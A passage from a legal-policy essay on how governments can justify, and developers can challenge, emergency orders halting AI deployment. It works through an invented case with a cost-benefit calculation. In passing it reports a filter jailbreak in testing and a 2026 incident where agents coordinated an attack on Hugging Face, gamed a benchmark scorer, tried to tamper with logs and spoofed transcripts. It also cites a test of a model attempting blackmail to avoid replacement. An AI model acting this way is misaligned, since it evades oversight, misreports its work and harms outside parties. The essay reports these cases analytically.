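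Supporters of the ruling object to a single judge halting a national policy that other judges have upheld. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the government could now keep applying an illegal policy to anyone who had not sued.

This limit does Larkfield little harm, since the Secretary's order names only Larkfield. The limit restricts whom a judge can protect, not how many officials the judge can restrain, so an order like Lin's can bind 17 agencies for one company's benefit. If the Secretary's order also barred hospitals from using the model, Larkfield could argue that complete relief requires leaving its customers free to buy it.

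If the government instead capped every developer's computing power, an injunction for Larkfield would leave its rivals under the cap. They would have to sue too or join a class action, in which a few parties represent everyone in the same position. A New Hampshire judge used a class action to block the citizenship order again within two weeks of *CASA*. Vacatur, which removes an agency's decision for everyone, may be another route, but the *CASA* majority left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act permits it. Vacatur does not work against the President's own orders, which the Act does not cover, so Lin added a permanent injunction to stop agencies from carrying out what President Trump had ordered.

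### What to do while the case runs

Companies usually obey the order and sue immediately. Disobeying risks heavy penalties and may make a judge reluctant to help. A company that obeys, however, will probably never recover the sales it loses. If the order requires an irreversible step, such as handing over model weights, Larkfield should ask for a temporary restraining order before the deadline. A judge can grant one within hours, and it normally lasts up to 14 days.

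The company also has to be careful about what it says in public, because it will want to reassure customers that little has changed while telling the judge that the damage is severe. The D.C. Circuit used Amodei's reassurances against Anthropic. Larkfield's lawyers should check announcements and staff messages against the company's sworn evidence of harm.

Negotiating may be faster than suing. The June 2026 export controls ended without a lawsuit by Anthropic, sooner than most courts would have ruled. But the time limit for suing keeps running during talks, and an official's promise to extend it may not bind the court. A judge may also doubt that the harm is urgent if a company waited weeks to sue. Larkfield can avoid both problems by filing first and negotiating afterwards, although officials may then be less willing to compromise.

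Larkfield can also ask the judge to limit the government's measures rather than halt them completely. It might accept the suspension for now and ask only to keep its weights in a secure facility, or to release the filtered model to a few hospitals that agree to monitoring. The government could then claim much less harm, and a judge who fears a blackout could grant the request without relying on Larkfield's view of the danger. But the government may quote the offer as an admission that the full release is dangerous, and the temporary compromise may last as long as the case. Larkfield should say in its motion that it offers these terms only until a ruling and still disputes the finding.

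## Building a record that would withstand review

Many of the government's defeats in the cases above happened because officials skipped steps before signing, such as estimating losses or asking the company for its side. The worked example below shows what those steps involve and how a developer's lawyers would test them.

### An invented 60-day order

The following case is invented, including the law and the test results. In it, Congress has replaced the law from the earlier Larkfield example with a stricter one. The Secretary of Commerce may block a developer's deployment of a model for up to 60 days, but only after finding in writing that deployment poses an imminent danger of severe harm to critical infrastructure and that no less intrusive measure would adequately reduce the danger. The new law does not mention cost.

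Larkfield plans to release a newer model, Tern, on 1 June. In early May, government testers gave Tern a copy of the software that controls switches in electricity substations and told it to take over. With Larkfield's misuse filter off, Tern succeeded in 31 of 40 runs. With the filter on, it succeeded in 12 of 40, because the testers found wording that got round the filter (a jailbreak). The best model already on public sale succeeded in 2 of 40.

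The officials begin by setting each part of the law beside the evidence for it.

| What the law requires | Evidence in the record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment of this model causes the danger | Tern succeeds in 12 of 40 runs with its filter on, the best public model in 2 of 40 | Whether rivals will catch up within 60 days |
| The danger is imminent | The release date, an intelligence report on a group seeking such a tool, and a repair schedule for the substations | Whether the group will act in June or July |
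| The harm would be severe | A grid operator's study of what happens if 200 substations disconnect at once | How long repairs would take |
| No milder measure is adequate | A comparison of four measures | Whether approved customers would keep their access secure |

Forty runs is a small sample, so the officials also give ranges. Twelve successes in 40 runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 18% to 45%, and two in 40 with a rate of about 1% to 17%. The ranges do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. Three successes in ten runs against one in ten would not have supported that conclusion.

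### From a test result to a blackout

The Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic warned of possible "backdoors", but Judge Lin's August order points out that nothing in the record described, even at a high level, how they would work. Nor did the record explain why the department's own tests of each new model would miss hidden changes. The officials in Tern's case therefore write out every step between the release and the harm, with the evidence for each:

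1. A hostile group opens accounts under stolen identities. Larkfield's reports on accounts it has banned show that groups already try this.
2. The group gets round the filter, as the testers did.
3. Tern finds and uses a flaw in the control software. The software's maker has confirmed the flaw.
4. The group reaches real substations. A survey found 400 that outsiders could reach through contractors' internet connections.
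5. At least 200 substations disconnect together and cause a blackout across several states, as in the grid operator's study.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the test copy had no guards and a real substation has them. The officials should admit this, since Larkfield will point it out.

They also have to explain why a 60-day pause would help, because an attack that comes in August instead of June does the same damage unless the software has been repaired by then. They answer that the software's maker has a repair ready and that utilities expect to install it in most of the exposed substations by late July. Engineers have faced a similar deadline with real models. Techdirt describes a call on which engineers heard that they had about two weeks to find flaws before 31 May, when the rest of the world would supposedly have caught up. One of them asked whether adversaries would then have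 their bugs by 2 June.

### The break-even calculation

The officials can estimate how likely the harm must be for the order to do more good than harm. The order pays if

**p × r × L > C**

The probability p that the harm happens within the 60 days if the government does nothing must exceed C ÷ (r × L), where r is the share of that risk the order removes, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the cost of the order.

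The officials estimate C at $3 billion: $0.4 billion in lost profit for Larkfield, $1.9 billion in lost benefits for customers, and $0.7 billion in losses because software makers cannot yet use Tern to find flaws in their own products. They exclude sales that move to a rival, because the country as a whole does not lose them.

They use $500 billion for L, which is within the range in *Business Blackout* (2015), a real study by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. The study estimated that a cyberattack cutting power to 93 million people in the United States would cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion.

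They set r at 0.5 because some attackers would use another model and some substations will still lack the repair in August. So p must exceed $3 billion ÷ (0.5 × $500 billion), or 1.2%.

Tern's 30% success rate in the tests is for one attempt on an unguarded copy, so it is not p. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 97% of the time, but a real substation is harder to reach. The officials estimate p by multiplying the chance that a capable group tries within 60 days by the chance that its attack causes the blackout. Their lowest estimate is 20% × 5%, or 1%. Their central estimate is 30% × 10%, or 3%, and their highest is 50% × 20%, or 10%. At the lowest estimate, the order would cost slightly more than it saves.

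The threshold moves a great deal with the other inputs.

| Assumption | C | L | r | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officials' figures | $3 billion | $500 billion | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Most attackers could use a rival's model | $3 billion | $500 billion | 0.1 | 6% |
| The blackout is smaller | $3 billion | $50 billion | 0.5 | 12% |
| The blackout is much worse | $3 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.6% |
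| The order costs more | $10 billion | $500 billion | 0.5 | 4% |
| High cost, small blackout and many rival models | $10 billion | $50 billion | 0.1 | 200%, so the order can never pay |

Larkfield's lawyers will often do better by challenging r than p. Nobody can prove how likely an attack is, but the lawyers can test whether a rival's model does the same thing as Larkfield's.

No general US statute requires officials to make this calculation before issuing an emergency order. In the MetLife case, Collyer faulted the Council for not estimating losses or considering cost, but she relied partly on the Council's own guidance and on the word "appropriate" in the statute. The Tern law lacks that word, so the government could argue that it need not consider cost at all. But officials would find it hard to compare milder measures without some idea of the burden each one imposes.

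Passing the test does not make the order lawful either. A 1.3% chance of losing $500 billion would justify the order in money terms, but a judge could still decide that the danger is not "imminent". The record also needs separate evidence on timing and location.

Relying on numbers is also risky for the government. The asbestos standard failed because the agency had relied on an estimate of 80 lives saved and could support only about half that. The officials should give ranges, name the source of each input and state the lowest figure at which they would still sign the finding. If they have no basis for a number, describing the uncertainty plainly is safer than giving a precise guess.

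### Comparing milder measures

With no measure in place, the expected loss at the central estimate is 3% of $500 billion, or $15 billion. The officials compare four ways to reduce it.

| Measure for 60 days | Share of risk removed | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 0.50 | $3.0 billion | $7.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Approved customers only | 0.45 | $1.2 billion | $6.75 billion | $5.55 billion |
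| Identity checks on all customers | 0.20 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Public release with a stronger filter | 0.15 | $0.3 billion | $2.25 billion | $1.95 billion |

A complete stop passes the break-even test, but letting approved customers such as grid companies and software makers use Tern saves $1.8 billion and gives up only a little protection. The Secretary therefore narrows the order to allow this. The threshold for p falls to about 0.5%, so the order now passes the test even at the officials' lowest estimate of 1%. The officials also note in the record that the order would still fail if p were 1%, r were 0.3 and the loss were $250 billion.

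The legal test is whether a milder measure would be adequate, not which measure has the highest net benefit. The Secretary must therefore also explain why the last two measures would be inadequate. Identity checks fail against a group with stolen documents, and testers still bypassed the stronger filter in 9 of 40 runs.

The mildest measure is a request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model, although it had no specific authority to block deployment and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A request is quick and the developer can refuse it, but it may leave a court with no finding to review. The Secretary should record that officials asked Larkfield to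 wait and how the company answered.

The June 2026 export controls show how a government's later decisions can raise the question of whether milder measures would have been enough. Two weeks after the shutdown, the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted most of the remaining restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards. Under a law like the one in Tern's case, Anthropic could have asked why officials had not started with those steps. The government's best answer would be that the new safeguards did not yet exist, but that would be a less convincing reason for not exempting trusted partners from the start.

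### The developer's reply, the signature and the end date

On 13 May the officials send Larkfield the draft finding and an unclassified summary of the tests, and ask for a reply by 18 May. Larkfield answers that the testers used an old filter, that public models have the same ability, and that its staff can ban a suspicious account within ten minutes.

The officials test the new filter on 19 May and get the 9 successes in 40. They concede that a public model sometimes succeeds, but explain that it does so much less often. On the bans, they point to logs showing that Tern usually took over the software within four minutes. They put Larkfield's reply in the record with their answers, including the concession.

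Each document needs an author, a date and a note of when the Secretary received it. The Pentagon's file on Anthropic shows why. Apart from a contractor's report dated 26 February, everything the government offered to support the designation was dated 2 or 3 March or came from the lawsuit. The contractor's report was dated two days after the Secretary's threat, and Lin found no evidence of the claimed risks in it. The government also relied on a news article that its own index dated 4 March, the day after the decision.

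In Tern's case, the Secretary reads the file, signs on 22 May and only then announces the order. The risk assessment comes from an official who is not negotiating with Larkfield.

The order runs from 1 June to 30 July, and the Secretary must review it by 30 June. It ends early if utilities repair 80% of the exposed substations or if Larkfield produces a filter that reduces Tern's success rate to that of the public model. To extend the order past 30 July, the Secretary needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

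### How the developer's lawyers would attack it

Larkfield's lawyers first look for a way to introduce evidence from outside the record. Lin accepted a sworn statement from Anthropic's head of public sector as background because the record did not explain how the technology worked. She also accepted the Pentagon's "very close" email as evidence of bad faith. It is harder for the company to add its own account of the model if the record already explains it fairly.

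The lawyers then go through the record item by item. In the table, a fatal flaw is one that better paperwork cannot fix. A curable flaw may lead a judge to cancel the order, but officials can correct it and sign the order again. A harmless flaw does not affect the outcome. Officials can also use the table as a checklist before they sign.

| What to check | Flaw | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The order also demands a copy of Tern's weights | Fatal to that demand |
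| Added danger | Public models succeed as often as Tern | Usually fatal, because stopping Tern would remove little risk |
| Path to harm | Nothing shows how an attacker would reach a real substation | Curable if the evidence exists, otherwise fatal |
| Likelihood and loss | One figure, with no range or source | Curable |
| Milder measures | The finding repeats the law's words and names no alternative | Curable |
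| Notice | Larkfield never saw the unclassified results | Curable, and seldom harmless |
| Author | The wrong official wrote the risk assessment | Curable |
| Timing | The Secretary announced the result before the evidence existed | Sometimes curable, but a second decision may look just as predetermined |
| Arithmetic | The finding gives 12 of 40 as 32% | Harmless |
| Index | A document has the wrong date, and officials can prove the right one | Harmless |

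These marks are predictions, and judges differ on which errors are harmless. Lin quoted an earlier ruling that an agency's complete failure to follow a required procedure is not harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. The D.C. Circuit majority was more forgiving about late notice to Anthropic. The size of an error also matters. An error that turns 30% into 32% changes nothing, but one that doubles the expected loss could decide the case.

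A flaw that officials can fix can help Larkfield more here than in a dispute over a permanent designation. If a judge cancels the order on 20 June and the officials need two weeks to redo their work, Larkfield can release Tern in the meantime, and the second order may start only a few weeks before the substations are safe.

### What real evidence officials had in 2026

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. They are useful because the developer knows the model best and has little reason to exaggerate its dangers. But the developer chose the tests, and some deliberately create extreme conditions.

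*Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. The test used a fictional scenario, written by Anthropic, in which an engineer was about to replace the model and the model had few options besides blackmail or accepting its replacement. The 84% is the rate of attempts in that scenario, and an official would be wrong to use it as the probability of blackmail in the real world.

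Outside tests avoid some of the developer's bias, but they need a comparison with other models. The June controls came after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and produce ways to exploit them. Anthropic replied that most of its models could do the same, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI #173* that the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and that two other models easily found the same weaknesses. If that is right, r was close to zero for this danger, whatever Fable's other abilities.

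He also thought Anthropic could not fix the problem without ruining the model's ability to write code. Anthropic later blocked the technique in most cases and accepted that its filter would stop more harmless requests. That supports the government's view that there was a problem to fix. It doesn't necessarily show that a complete shutdown was the way to get it fixed, and no judge reviewed the evidence.

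Incident reports can show what AI systems do outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents within four hours found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

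For the Tern record, this is good evidence that agents can attack a real company's systems together without being told to, but much weaker evidence that Tern would black out a region. The investigators were studying another company's models, and they concluded that those agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

Larkfield's lawyers would also raise the investigation's limits. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to their report as reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and mostly studied one week that OpenAI had defined as the relevant period. In the government's favour, the investigators took no payment, and they wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

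Of the transcripts examined, 7% were spoofed, so an agent's own account of its actions may be false. If each transcript has a 7% chance of being false, independently of the others, a finding that quotes five has about a 30% chance of including at least one false transcript. Officials should check transcripts against records the agents could not alter, such as the victim's network logs. They should also put the full report in the record instead of a news summary, so that a judge can see its stated limits.

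### A developer's own warnings

The November think-tank brief that Foretek reported used Anthropic's own warnings against it, and officials can do the same to any developer. Agencies do not have to follow trial evidence rules, so officials can put a chief executive's essay or interview into the record, and a judge may ask why the company now disagrees with those statements.

A specific warning is more useful than a general one. A statement that advanced AI could someday cause a catastrophe does not show that Tern will cause one by 30 July. Anthropic's decision to limit the first release of Mythos to selected partners is stronger evidence, because it concerned one model and the company gave something up. But the company could still argue that its own caution had already dealt with the danger.

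In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) treats uncertainty itself as a security concern, as Thayer does. That reasoning is somewhat persuasive when the military is choosing a supplier, but it would justify an order like the one against Tern for any developer, since every developer is uncertain about its newest model.

Using warnings as evidence may also make developers less willing to give them. Nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees told the California court that the Pentagon's action would "chill open deliberation" about AI's risks (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*). They were objecting to the designation as a punishment, but the same concern applies to using warnings as evidence. Companies will make their system cards vague rather than frank if doing so lets them avoid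 an order.

The government cannot reasonably ignore what a developer knows about its own model. A fair compromise would treat a developer's warning as a reason to investigate but require officials to run their own test before relying on it. Congress could require this by statute. Until it does, officials should at least quote the developer's safeguards alongside its warnings, because a judge who finds that they quoted selectively may distrust the rest of the record.

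### What a developer should document beforehand

Larkfield had five days to answer the draft finding, which is too short to start new research. A developer should have these documents ready before each major release:

- test results with the safeguards on and off, showing the model version and the number of runs;
- the same tests on the best public models;
- a plan for limiting access to approved customers, including how long it would take to start;
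- the monthly cost of a halt to the company and its customers, with an employee who can swear to the figures; and
- a dated log of what the company told officials and what they answered.

A developer should also know who its users are. The June order covered even citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), and the company had no way to limit access to Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider controls for checking nationality. These controls could let a developer obey a narrow order without shutting down its whole service, but they intrude on users' privacy, and a developer may decide against them.

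These documents can also help the government. The government may use a test that finds a serious weakness as its first exhibit against the developer, and sending the test to a lawyer does not make the result itself confidential. Avoiding such tests is still a poor strategy, because the government's test would then be the only one in the record. It is safer to test, record what the developer did about each weakness, and state the test conditions in the same sentence as any alarming percentage.

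### Whether this would slow the government too much

An attacker will not wait for officials to compare four measures and answer letters. Compiling the Tern record took more than two weeks, which officials had only because Larkfield had announced a release date. The real controls on Fable 5 came days after its release, following what Reddie calls a "frenzied process" inside the administration. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that urgency can justify giving notice after the decision.

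The invented figures allow a rough test of this objection. Suppose Tern were already public and the danger were spread evenly over the 60 days. A complete stop on the first day would have a net benefit of $4.5 billion. The narrower order would have a net benefit of $5.55 billion if it also began on the first day, but that benefit falls by about $92 million for each day officials spend preparing it. If they need more than about 11 days, stopping everything on the first day would have been better.

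They can do both. The law permits orders of up to 60 days, so the Secretary could sign a complete stop for seven days on a short record and use the week to prepare the narrower order. The first record, perhaps three pages long, would describe the test, the path from the model to the harm, and the most obvious milder measure, with a reason for rejecting it for now. It would also list what the officials did not yet know and state when Larkfield could reply. A judge has good reason to accept thin evidence for a week, but much less reason to accept the same record for a second or third.

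This arrangement has its own danger, since officials could keep signing short orders that expire before a court can rule. Congress could limit that by requiring new evidence for each renewal.

Agencies can also do some of the slowest work before an emergency. They can agree on test methods, find engineers who already have security clearances and draft the letter requesting a developer's reply. Most usefully, they can run their attack tests on the leading public models every month. Officials would then know on the first day whether a new model adds any danger beyond what those models already pose, the point Anthropic disputed in June.
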